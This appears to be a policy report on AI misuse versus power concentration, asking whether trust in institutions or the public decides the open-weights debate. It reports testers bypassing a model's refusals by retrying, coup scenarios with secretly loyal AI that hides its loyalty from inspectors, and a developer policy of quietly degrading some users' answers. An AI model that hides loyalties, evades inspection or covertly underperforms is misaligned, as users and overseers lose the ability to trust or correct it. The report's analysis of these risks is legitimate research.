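# Trust in governments, AI developers and the public as a source of disagreement over AI misuse and concentrated power

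## AI misuse, concentrated power and the meaning of a crux

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about who should have it. Some mainly fear that a government or company will use AI to seize power permanently, and they usually want the technology to be widely available. Others mainly fear that members of the public will use it to cause death or destruction on a large scale, and they usually want someone to control access. Many people have both fears and disagree only about which should take priority.

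The fear of misuse and the fear of concentrated power can favor different decisions about the same AI model. Suppose a developer, meaning a company or laboratory that trains the most capable AI models, has a new model that is extremely good at finding flaws in software. A hospital could use it to find and patch flaws in its own systems, but a criminal gang could use it to find the same flaws and lock the hospital out of its records. The developer could release the model with "open weights", which means publishing the billions of numbers, set by training, that make up the working model. Anyone could then download, run and modify it. The developer could instead keep the weights on its own machines and sell supervised access, watching what customers ask for and cutting off suspicious ones. Or it could hand the model to a government and let officials decide who else gets it.

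Someone who mainly fears misuse will object to publishing a model's weights because it is permanent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that once the weights are out, users can remove the safeguards and pass copies on, and the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Sometimes the safeguards are weak to begin with. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, occasionally refused a hacking task, and AISI's testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power will value the same permanence, because the owner of a copy can run it privately, send no data back to the developer, and count on nobody changing it or switching it off. This might matter a good deal to a newspaper investigating a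 ministry, for example.

Supervised access already exists. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model, Fable 5, to all users and restricted another, Mythos 5, to partners in its Glasswing programme, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A person worried about misuse can see this as a fair compromise, since chosen defenders get the tool and the company can still close accounts. But someone worried about power will notice that the company picks the defenders and keeps an unsupervised copy for itself. Asawa and Gonzalez (2026) add in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that developers also decide which outside evaluators get access, what they may examine and how much of the result becomes public.

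A person worried about misuse may prefer that a government control the model, because very few people would then have access to it. The same option most alarms many people who fear concentrated power, because a government already has an army and a police force. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, name heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to stage a coup with AI. They reason that even dictators today depend on soldiers and civil servants, any of whom can refuse an order, and that AI able to do those jobs would end this dependence. A company's control of a model can also be hard to separate from a government's. Days after the June launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended access to both models.

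"Wide access" here means the policy aim of putting capable AI in as many independent hands as possible. Publication helps achieve this. "Controlled access" means letting a developer or a government decide who may use dangerous capabilities. Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, describes much the same choice as an axis from control to distribution, and warns that a measure that lowers one risk may raise another.

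### Open and closed models in late 2026

How much one developer's choice matters depends on what other developers have already published. The most capable models are closed, so their weights are private. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open models are Chinese. In July 2026 AISI estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. On 70 short tasks, the best open model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in that attack as Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. These results put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open models of January to September 2025. A full-length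 run of the network attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 with either Opus model.

AISI cautioned that these results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, the next model to take the lead among open models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but stayed far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks, and that it helped with attacks without refusing.

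So a developer that keeps a hacking model closed gives defenders more time, some months on the July figures and perhaps longer for the hardest skills. This limits what both policies can achieve. Controlled access cannot keep a capability from the public for long if another developer publishes a similar one. Wide access currently gives the public an older model while a few companies keep the newest, and Asawa and Gonzalez concede that weaker open models alone would not break up the concentration of power. Some safety experts expect the United States to ban open weights anyway. Hedlin thinks a ban would be a big mistake, because Chinese open models would keep spreading in other countries and the United States would have given up its chance to make such models safer.

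### Misuse and the developer's intent

In ordinary speech, a president who used AI to rig an election would be misusing it. Technical writing on AI safety often has a narrower meaning in view, and the difference matters a great deal here. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the approach of the developer Google DeepMind to severe harm from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which they mean roughly AI that matches very skilled adults across most mental work. They sort the dangers into four areas:

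- Misuse: a user intentionally gets the system to cause harm, against the intent of the developer.
- Misalignment: the system itself knowingly causes harm, again against the intent of the developer.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: harm comes out of the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, and nobody intends it.

None of the four categories covers deliberate harm by the developer. Suppose the head of an AI developer orders its best model to break into the phones of every member of a parliament and find material for blackmail. This is not misuse, because no user has gone against the developer's intent, and it is not misalignment, because the model is doing what the developer wants. It is not a mistake either, because the model was told what the material is for, and it is not a structural risk, because somebody intends the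 harm.

Shah and colleagues say that the areas are not exhaustive. They chose them to group dangers that call for similar countermeasures, and a developer can write little into its own safety plan to stop itself. They do mention power in two places. Under misuse, they remark that AI may concentrate power in whoever controls it, because a person who can automate the work needs fewer accomplices. Under structural risks, they mention dictatorships that become practically impossible to undo, an outcome often called lock-in. The gap is still revealing, because their remedies for misuse, which include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users, vetting them and guarding the weights against theft, all leave the developer holding the complete model. A reader who trusts the developer will think the model belongs there, but one who doesn't will think the plan protects the most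 dangerous user.

The clause about intent also has an odd consequence for governments. A security service that buys access and spies on journalists is misusing AI if this breaches the developer's terms, but not if the developer agreed to the spying beforehand, even though the journalists are no better off. Shah and colleagues quote an older definition of "malicious use" by Brundage and colleagues (2018) as similar to their own, but the older definition avoids this problem because it covers any individual or organisation, including a developer, that uses AI to undermine the security of others.

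This report keeps "misuse" and "power concentration" as separate terms. Widening "misuse" to include coups and blackmail by developers would make it cover dangers with opposite remedies, since restricting public access to a model may protect people from a terrorist but expose them to a tyrant. "Misuse" from here on means a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, mainly mass harm by individuals or small groups, whatever the developer intended. "Power concentration" means a small group using AI to gain control over others that the rest of society can no longer check or reverse. It need not begin with a plot. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report on coups, told Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that control of the world's political and economic decisions could also pass gradually to a small elite.

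Other writers separate the dangers in a similar way. Quartz's summary of *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, lists misuse by individuals and misuse by states as separate AI risks. Barak discusses catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power among a few humans under separate headings.

### AI that obeys somebody

Both fears assume that the AI follows instructions. The gang's model finds the hole in the hospital's software because somebody told it to, and the general's drones surround the parliament for the same reason. A third and better-known fear is that an advanced AI system will instead pursue its own aims and take control from everybody. Alignment is the problem of preventing this by making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. An aligned system can still do terrible things if those are the goals, and better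 alignment might even make it more useful to people who want to misuse it.

A coup by people using AI differs from a takeover by AI in who gives the orders, though the events themselves could look much alike. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that the two have closely similar threat models and that many of the same precautions help against both, such as monitoring what AI systems do and keeping insiders from tampering with their training. They also describe a case between the two, a "secretly loyal" system, which appears to serve the law and its users while it works for one person, perhaps the chief executive who had the loyalty trained into it. Such a system is misaligned from its users' point of view but aligned with the person it secretly serves. Because it obeys a person, this report counts it as a route to power concentration.

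Two people can therefore agree about how hard alignment is, and even that developers will solve it, but still want opposite things done with the hacking model, because making an AI reliably follow instructions doesn't settle who should give them.

### The swap test for a crux

A crux is a belief that, if a person changed it, would change their conclusion too. LessWrong's *Double Crux*, an entry on a web forum about reasoning, gives the example of two people who disagree over whether a lake is safe to swim in because one believes it has crocodiles and the other believes it doesn't. If either changed their mind about the crocodiles, they would also change their mind about swimming. The idea comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. *Double Crux* (Sabien, 2017), a public explanation by one of the center's instructors, defines the term more exactly. When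 two people disagree about a conclusion A and about another statement B, B is a crux for both if each accepts that A is true if B is true and false if B is false. In Sabien's example, A is that schoolchildren should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes.

One way to test for that condition is to imagine two people who disagree swapping their answers on one belief, with their other beliefs unchanged, and see whether their conclusions swap too. For example, Ines wants the developer to publish the hacking model, while Tom wants it to sell supervised access. Ines thinks a company or government with sole control of such models would probably abuse it, and that very few members of the public would try to do mass harm. Tom thinks the reverse. They agree on the rest, including how capable the model is, how well defenders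 can keep up and how bad each disaster would be. If swapping their opinions of these actors would lead Ines to favor supervised access and Tom to favor publication, those opinions were a crux for both.

The swap can also fail. Tom may believe that attacking software is so much easier than defending it that ten hostile people worldwide would be enough. Adopting Ines's kinder view of the public would not change his mind then, because even she would accept that there are ten. His position depends instead on his belief about the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it. In other cases, one of the two changes sides and the other doesn't. Sabien also allows for cases in which a person has eight reasons and any five would be enough, so no single one is decisive.

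People can't exchange single beliefs like this, because their beliefs are connected. Someone who stopped trusting their government would probably also revise what they thought of its warnings about hackers. The test leaves out these connections to isolate what one belief contributes, so it does not predict how a real person would change their mind.

This report examines the claim that trust passes the test, meaning that differences in trust explain much of the dispute between wide and controlled access. Trust in an actor here means a low estimate of the chance that the actor, given a power, will use it to cause catastrophic harm. Trust comes in several kinds, and there is a break-even point at which it changes the decision. Asawa and Gonzalez find that people who share goals such as democratic accountability and avoiding catastrophe are reaching very different conclusions about open models,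 which is one reason to take the claim seriously. If they are right, differences in values cannot fully explain the dispute, and part of it must come from disagreement about facts or people.

The crux may instead be whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Barak expects AI to favour defenders of software, because it makes bugs cheap to fix and could give a small hospital a round-the-clock security team. On cyber risk, Barak therefore wants at least as much effort to go into spreading the tools as into blocking attackers. On biological weapons, where the balance looks less clear to Barak, the essay treats restrictions on what models will answer as a way to gain time for better defences. Nothing in the argument suggests that Barak trusts the public more with software than with germs, so the difference in advice seems to come from the offence-defence balance rather than from trust.

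## What trust means here and when it decides the question

Ines does not trust the company that built the hacking model, and Tom does not trust the public. Neither has said what they expect to go wrong, or how likely it would have to be to change the decision. Ines may think the chief executive wants power, or she may think the chief executive is decent but the company is careless with its passwords. Better security would fix the password problem, but it would only help a power-hungry chief executive keep sole control of the model.

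Trust also covers some tasks and not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as generally a three-part relation, in which one party trusts another to do a particular thing. Tom can trust a government to guard a model against thieves and still doubt that it would obey a court order to stop using the model on journalists.

### Intentions, competence, constraints and successors

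People who say they trust a developer with a dangerous model may mean that its leaders are decent, that its staff are good at their jobs, that outsiders could stop it, or that whoever runs it next will be all right too. Any of these can be true even if the others are false.

Because intentions are hard to see from outside, some philosophers look at incentives. Russell Hardin, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that trustworthy people look after our interests because they want to keep their relationship with us going. By that standard, a developer that depends on subscriptions has a reason to treat the public well, but the reason may not last. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that governments have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and content, because citizens work and pay taxes. Governments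 would lose this reason if AI companies supplied most of their revenue.

An institution with good intentions can still be incompetent. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on who might cause an engineered pandemic, attributes more than 80% of the risk from state weapons programmes to accidental or unauthorised releases, and considers a government that had such a weapon unlikely to release it on purpose. *Trust and Distrust* (D’Cruz, 2020) suggests that doubts about competence may apply to only one field, so a person can think a ministry hopeless at computer security and still take its advice on vaccines. A person who thinks the ministry lies will probably distrust it on both subjects.

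The public's incompetence is reassuring, because most people who would like to start an epidemic don't know how. Part of the fear about AI is that it will teach them. Someone could therefore become much more afraid of the public as models improve, without changing their opinion of the public's intentions.

Constraints are the courts, rivals, auditors and employees that could stop an actor from abusing its power. Ines might think no better of the chief executive but still accept company control of the hacking model if outside inspectors could see every use of it. Many philosophers would say she is then relying on the company rather than trusting it, since trust involves leaving someone free to let you down. But with large institutions, people have little besides constraints to rely on. *Trust in Institutions and Governance* (2020) notes that the mechanisms that work between two people or in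 a small community are often unavailable when the other party is a branch of government. Members of the public also face constraints, such as the police and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

Trusting someone with power also means trusting whoever holds it next. In episode 46 of the AXRP podcast (2025), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on coups, recalled that Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but that by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. A Venezuelan who favoured a stronger presidency in 1970 was therefore trusting future presidents whom nobody had yet heard of. 80,000 Hours gives two reasons to worry about later holders of power: people willing to seize it probably have other bad traits, and those whose position is secure have no incentive to keep looking after everyone else. Publishing a model's weights also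 requires trust in future users, because someone who is twelve today can download them in ten years.

### Trust and trustworthiness

All of these are opinions about an actor, and the actor may not deserve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust an attitude and trustworthiness a property. Bernie Madoff was widely trusted while he took billions of dollars from investors over almost two decades. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, use the case to argue that "more trust" is a foolish aim. They argue that people should aim to place trust and mistrust well, by judging whether an institution is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. They add that many failures happen when one side exploits knowing more than the other, and that publishing information does not close this gap if outsiders lack the time or expertise to assess it.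 AI developers likewise know far more about their newest models than customers or regulators do.

So people can find a crux without resolving it. Ines and Tom may learn that they disagree because they have different opinions of the company, and still not know whether the company is safe.

Treating trust as a low estimate of risk is one philosophical view among several. Critics object that it does not distinguish trust from mere reliance. People rely on alarm clocks, but an alarm clock that breaks has not betrayed anyone. The objection matters little when deciding who gets access to an AI model, because a member of parliament who is blackmailed is harmed whether or not they trusted the blackmailer. Motives still matter because they help predict whether good behaviour will last.

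### The worst few among millions

Tom may think as highly of ordinary people as Ines, who wants AI in everyone's hands. He worries about the exceptions. If 100 million people use a model and one in a million of them would like to kill a great many others, there are a hundred such users. Everyone else's kindness makes no difference unless they can stop those hundred.

Sotos (2017) expressed this worry as a formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. If E actors are able to end civilisation, and each independently has a chance P of doing so in a given year, civilisation survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey). As a rough stand-in for E, Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had each published at least five papers involving genetic techniques over eight years. With that many actors, civilisation has at least an even chance of lasting a century only if P is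 at most about one in 26 million.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) gives a smaller example. If 3,000 biologists know how to end civilisation and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it each year, civilisation lasts a median of 231 years. With 30,000 biologists, it lasts 23. The calculation also works when the risk is uneven, because someone three times as likely to do it counts as three people. If one capable person is certain to act this year, the number of others makes no difference.

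Nobody knows the true value of P, but Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used case studies, comparisons with other rare events and expert interviews to estimate something similar, the yearly chance that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti combines the number of people able to make the virus, the chance that someone stops them, the share who would try, and the chance (about 20%) that an attack takes off. The share who would try each year is tiny, from about one in 100 million to three in 10 million, depending on their training. Righetti then supposes that AI coaching lets another 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning the attack. The number of people able to do it rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic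 rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Eleven reviewers gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%. Righetti also assumes that AI would make less skilled people about twice as likely to try, but most of the increase comes from the larger number who could, so a person can accept these figures and still think well of almost everyone.

A few powerful actors can still be more likely to carry out an attack than many weak ones. *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) models a biological attack as a series of steps, any of which an actor may fail. Powerful actors are much more likely to complete every step, so they are the more likely culprits when there are many steps. With fewer steps, the weak actors can quickly become the more likely ones. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main barrier, so an AI system that helped only with the easy steps would add little risk.

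The cost of running a model can itself be a barrier to misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the risk of misuse from the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced attackers, because serving and retraining such models takes expertise. Publishing one therefore does not immediately create 100 million capable users. But AISI's simulated network attack cost little, which suggests that money is not much of a barrier in hacking.

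Trusting an institution means trusting a few people who each have a great deal of power. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a head of government would use AI to seize permanent power might sound reassuring, but if each of 100 million users had the same chance of causing a catastrophe, the world could expect 100,000 catastrophes a year. For trusting the public to be as safe, each user would have to be far less likely to cause a catastrophe than a head of government. Outsiders can also learn leaders' names, study their records and keep watch on them, which nobody can do with 100 million strangers.

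### Whether a corrupt institution could still be safer

People often explain the dispute over open models by saying that supporters trust the public more than the people in charge. IESE's *The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other* says the opponents' case implies that only some key people and companies can handle the technology. If trust were all that divided the two sides, anyone who wanted controlled access should work on making institutions more trustworthy, and supporters of open models would come to agree as those efforts succeeded.

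But someone can share Ines's low opinion of institutions and still prefer Tom's policy. They may think that even a corrupt, badly run body in charge of AI would be better than AI for everyone, because selfish officials gain nothing from mass death, while a few members of the public want it. They may also think that disgust at a small, secretive clique can lead people to accept a larger chance of annihilation. Someone with this view accepts that officials are likely to abuse AI but thinks this would be less bad than misuse by the public, so the dispute is now about severity.

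The reply works only if the rulers are merely greedy. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. The organisation accepts that completely secure rulers would have less reason to silence or torture dissidents, but does not find this very convincing. How severe people expect a seizure of power to be therefore depends partly on what they think the rulers would intend. Two people who think a seizure equally likely can still disagree about its severity if one expects the rulers to steal and the other expects them to act like Pol Pot.

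### A break-even calculation

A calculation with invented numbers can combine likelihood and severity. Under wide access, 100 million people (N) use a model, and each has a 1 in 10 billion chance (p) per year of using it to cause a catastrophe. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 1%. There is also a 0.2% chance each year that a small group seizes lasting power.

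Controlled access cuts the yearly risk of misuse to 0.1%, but it raises the yearly risk of a seizure from 0.2% to x. If the two disasters are equally bad, wide access has a combined risk of 1.2% and controlled access has a combined risk of 0.1% plus x, so control is better if x is below 1.1%. If a seizure is only half as bad as a misuse catastrophe, seizure risk counts for half. The weighted risk is then 1.1% for wide access and 0.1% plus half of x for controlled access, so control is better if x is below 2.0%.

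In general, the break-even x equals 0.2% plus the reduction in misuse risk divided by k, where k is how many times as bad a seizure is as a misuse catastrophe. The table repeats the calculation for other values of p, assuming control always removes about nine-tenths of the misuse risk.

| Yearly chance per user (p) | Misuse risk, wide access | Misuse risk, controlled access | Break-even x, equally bad | Break-even x, seizure half as bad |
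|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.29% | 0.38% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 9.5% | 1.0% | 8.7% | 17.2% |

Ines and Tom think the disasters are equally bad. Ines puts p at 1 in 100 billion and expects control to raise the risk of a seizure, x, to 1%. That is above her break-even of 0.29%, so she wants wide access. Tom puts p at 1 in 10 billion and x at 0.4%, which is below his break-even of 1.1%, so he wants control. If they swap both numbers, or only p, they also swap conclusions. If they swap only x, neither changes their mind. With these numbers, trust in the public is a crux for them and trust in the controller isn't, even if they argue only about the government.

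Small yearly risks add up. At the original p, the chance of at least one misuse catastrophe in thirty years is about 26% under wide access and 3% under control. Over the same period, a 0.2% yearly chance of a seizure of power grows to about 6%, and a 1.1% yearly chance grows to 28%. The break-even barely moves, because both risks have grown. With p ten times higher, wide access carries a 95% chance of a misuse catastrophe within thirty years. At the matching break-even of 8.7% a year, control is equally bad, with a more than 90% chance of a seizure, so nobody should want either policy.

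The length of the period matters more if one disaster lasts longer than the other. Suppose society recovers from a misuse catastrophe in five years but never recovers from a seizure of power. A seizure at a random point in the thirty years leaves an average of fifteen years of dictatorship. If a year of either disaster is equally bad, a seizure is three times as bad overall, and the break-even falls from 1.1% to 0.5%. 80,000 Hours says such a regime might last because people whose work AI has taken over cannot usefully strike, and because AI systems could preserve a dictator's values after his or her death. A misuse catastrophe could also be permanent, for example if a plague ended civilisation.

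Real estimates can replace some of the invented numbers. If control could undo the whole effect of AI in Righetti's scenario, the yearly risk would fall from 1.0% to 0.15%, and the break-even would be about 1.05%. Using the reviewers' medians, it would be 0.7%. But Righetti's 90% range for the 1.0% figure runs from 0.15% to about 13%, which would put the break-even between roughly 0.2% and 13%. With a range that wide, two careful readers of the report could agree about every government and company and still choose opposite policies.

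There is less evidence for x. Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was perhaps 10%, but called the number "very made up" and did not say by when. That is about 1.05% a year if spread over ten years, or about 0.35% a year over thirty. Neither figure can serve as x, because Davidson was estimating the total risk, and the decision depends on how much of that risk controlled access would add or remove.

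### When other beliefs decide instead

Trust affects the calculation through p and x. A strong enough belief about defence, severity, reversibility or whether control is feasible can make both irrelevant.

If defences stopped 99 of every 100 attacks that would otherwise succeed, the yearly risk of misuse under wide access would fall from 1% to 0.01%. Control could then be worthwhile only if it added less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk of a seizure. Even if p were ten times higher, the limit would be less than a tenth of a point. Ines and Tom could both choose wide access without changing their opinions of the public. The other extreme is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a vulnerable world, where even ten hostile people would be enough.

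The policy may itself affect how strong the defences are. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that Washington and the AI industry pour resources into restricting access and underfund measures that would help society withstand cyberattacks. If so, the 0.1% figure for misuse under control is too low, because attackers who eventually got a similar model would find hospitals and banks less prepared.

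Control also helps only if it keeps attackers out. *AI security policy* argues that nobody can in practice prevent misuse by sophisticated users, who can turn to open models, and that policy should deal with the consequences. Because open models are only months behind the best closed ones, control might remove only a tenth of the misuse risk. The original break-even would then drop from 1.1% to 0.3%. If p were also ten times higher, the break-even would return to 1.1%, so someone ten times as suspicious of the public as Tom, but sceptical about control, would accept no more risk of a seizure than Tom does.

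How well control works depends on who the attackers are. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, sharing easily discovered information does little harm if attackers are few and highly skilled, because they probably know it already or will find it themselves. Publicising the same information can be dangerous if attackers are numerous and unskilled. A developer that delays publication is therefore likely to hold back amateurs for longer than it holds back a foreign intelligence service.

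How bad people think each outcome would be can outweigh everything else. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be a hundred times worse than a misuse catastrophe will reject control if it adds even a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk, while someone who thinks it would be a hundredth as bad will accept control until the yearly chance of a seizure of power reaches about 90%. These people may be picturing different events. In Righetti's scenario, the central estimate is 2.5 million deaths if an attack takes off, whereas the catastrophe in Sotos's formula is the end of civilisation.

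Policies, like disasters, differ in how reversible they are. Publishing a model is permanent, but a developer that holds one back today can still publish it next year. This is a reason to wait, unless whoever holds the model in the meantime uses it to stop anyone else from ever getting one.

Control can be broad or narrow, so treating it as a single policy with a single x is also too crude. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) describes the central disagreement over openness as being about how much centralised control is justified. Open Forum's *Balance of terror* objects to people who present authoritarian concentration as the only alternative to unrestricted access. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak worries about reserving advanced AI for "the blessed few" but accepts narrow restrictions against specific, measurable risks.

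Both sides can accept a narrow restriction. A rule that stops models from helping to design pathogens could cut Tom's estimate of the misuse risk from 1.0% to 0.3% while raising the risk of a seizure of power only from 0.2% to 0.25%. Tom accepts it easily. Ines accepts it too, because even on her lower estimate of p, misuse falls from 0.1% to 0.03%, and that 0.07-point reduction is larger than the 0.05 points added to the risk of a seizure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats models case by case, since some might allow acute misuse if their weights were open and others might concentrate a great deal of power if their weights were closed.

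### Copycats, defenders and rival controllers

The formula for misuse assumes that users act independently, but attackers copy one another, and a war or a new ideology can make many people dangerous at once. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that whether people misuse AI depends on many social factors. Suppose p is zero in nine years out of ten and ten times its usual value in the tenth. The chance of a catastrophe over the decade is the same as before, but all of it falls in one year, when the risk is 9.5%. A developer that supervised access could restrict it for that year and get most of the benefit of permanent control, but it could not do this if it had published the weights.

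In the formula, every extra user also adds risk. Supporters of wide access expect most users to reduce it, because they could use the model to defend themselves and others. Sotos allows for defence by lowering the number of actors able to succeed. If widespread defensive use stopped half of all attacks, misuse under wide access would fall to 0.5% a year and the break-even would fall from 1.1% to 0.6%.

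Whether several controllers are safer than one depends on whether each can act alone. If three developers hold the model and each has a 0.5% yearly chance of seizing power with it, the total risk is about 1.5% a year. If a company and a government must both approve any dangerous use, and each has an independent 2% chance of turning bad in a given year, the chance that both do is 0.04%. If one president has picked the people in charge of both, those chances are no longer independent, and the combined risk rises most of the way to 2%.

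Adding controllers can even backfire. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warns that more security forces at nuclear sites may produce less security. A guard may skip a check because they expect a colleague to do it, and every new guard is another person who might help a thief. 80,000 Hours sees a similar problem in AI, where government oversight of companies could make it harder for a company to grab power but easier for officials to do so.

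Rivals, too, are a check only if they act. Davidson said on AXRP that a company planning a coup would have much more trouble if a competitor's AI controlled half the military. But when the interviewer suggested that mixed loyalties among AI systems would make a coup harder, Davidson answered that having 10% of the systems secretly loyal would be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

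## The argument from distrust of governments and developers to wide access

Ines wants the developer to publish the hacking model largely because she expects controlled access to raise the yearly chance of a lasting seizure of power from 0.2% to 1%. The argument behind an estimate like hers has five steps:

1. Advanced AI will be able to do the work of the soldiers, officials and other workers whose cooperation rulers need today.
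2. Controlled access would leave the most capable AI with a few people.
3. Nobody can rely on those people, or on their successors, not to seize power with it.
4. A government that took power this way might never lose it.
5. Wide access would prevent this.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made an early version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), responding to a proposal that governments should license the development of the most capable models. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a pen or a computer. In Howard's view, the only way to stop the public misusing such a model is to withhold it and offer a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The company's staff would still have the full model, and anyone who craved power would try to join them, bribe them or steal a copy.

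Although thieves could easily copy a restricted model, Howard expected the copies to go to the rich and the unscrupulous, while people who obeyed the law kept using the restricted service. Howard also accepted that some people would use open models to hurt others, but counted on a much larger number using them for protection. To deal with the dangerous few, Howard preferred regulating risky uses and securing equipment such as DNA printers, which would be a big job but a smaller one than restricting the world's computers.

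### Coups without soldiers

Established democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. *AI-enabled coups* describes four ways someone could use military AI to get around these barriers.

In one scenario, a government threatened by a rival rushes to replace soldiers with robots. The president, as commander-in-chief, presses for robots that obey presidential orders, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the president without deciding which comes first. When the president later gives an illegal order, such as closing the legislature, some of the robots carry it out.

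In another, the plotter is the chief executive of an AI developer. The executive replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that follow instructions, then tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation passes this loyalty on to the next. The army eventually buys weapons that these systems designed. Its inspectors don't find the loyalty because the developer's AI is better at hiding it than their AI is at detecting it, so the executive can command the weapons at any time.

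A plotter with much better hacking AI than anyone else could instead break into the army's robots, disable some and take control of the rest. Hacking enough of them at once would be more plausible if one developer's AI had designed most of them, because they might well share the same flaws.

The remaining route works even if the army uses no AI. A company whose AI has automated research and manufacturing could secretly build its own drone force. Today, raising a private army takes many people and a long time, so somebody would notice and stop it.

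None of these plotters would need to control the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out, and Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that this happens when the plotters convince everyone that they have already won.

AI could also help with older methods of seizing power, which produced more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. If most officers take advice from the same AI system, plotters who hacked it could make it tell those officers that the army already supports the coup. An elected leader could take power more slowly and mostly within the law. Governments seldom use some of their legal powers because they lack the staff, and cheap AI officials would let a leader enforce minor rules against every opponent.

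Hadshar puts more weight than Davidson does on changes that involve no coup. In the future she describes, Americans still vote, but party officials choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so voters pick whoever offers the best handouts, and a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment among themselves. She compares this to countries that rely on oil revenue. By her rough figures, oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, and only Norway is a healthy democracy. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong enough before the oil arrived, or because 30% is too little to do the damage. The second explanation would bode badly for democracy in a country that got nearly all its revenue from AI.

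All of this requires AI far more capable than anything available when *AI-enabled coups* came out in April 2025. Hadshar's interviewer, Qureshi, pointed out that armies are also slow to adopt new technology. This makes Hadshar more worried, because an army that has put off using AI for years will have little practice at vetting AI systems when a war forces it to adopt them quickly.

Qureshi's better objection to the economic story is that retired and unemployed people keep the vote even though the economy doesn't depend on them. Hadshar replied that universal suffrage is far from worldwide, and 80,000 Hours puts the number of people in countries without free and fair elections at almost six billion. She added that beliefs about who deserves a vote could change quickly once AI produces much of what people read. These are reasons not to be complacent, but they hardly show that the government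 of an established democracy would stop listening to its citizens. The case is stronger for armies, where automating a few units might be enough, than for economies, where AI would have to replace almost everyone.

### Who would hold the most capable AI

Howard thought in 2023 that a company could train its own leading model for about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could have afforded. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski wrote in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the cost had reached billions by July 2026. The number of leading developers could shrink further if the first to automate AI research pulls far ahead, or if a government merges them into a single project to keep their models away from terrorists and rival states. Access could also narrow inside each developer. Executives might demand unmonitored use of the newest models,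 arguing that it makes them more productive, while the researchers who use those models today might be replaced by them.

Konwinski gives an Anthropic policy as an example of how a developer can use its position. The policy allowed the company's AI to give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. This was trivial compared with a coup, but the users had no way of knowing that their answers were worse. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it.

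Controlled access would cause only part of this concentration. If the best models cost billions to train, few organisations will have one, whatever the law allows. In her estimate, Ines can therefore blame controlled access only for the risk that it adds.

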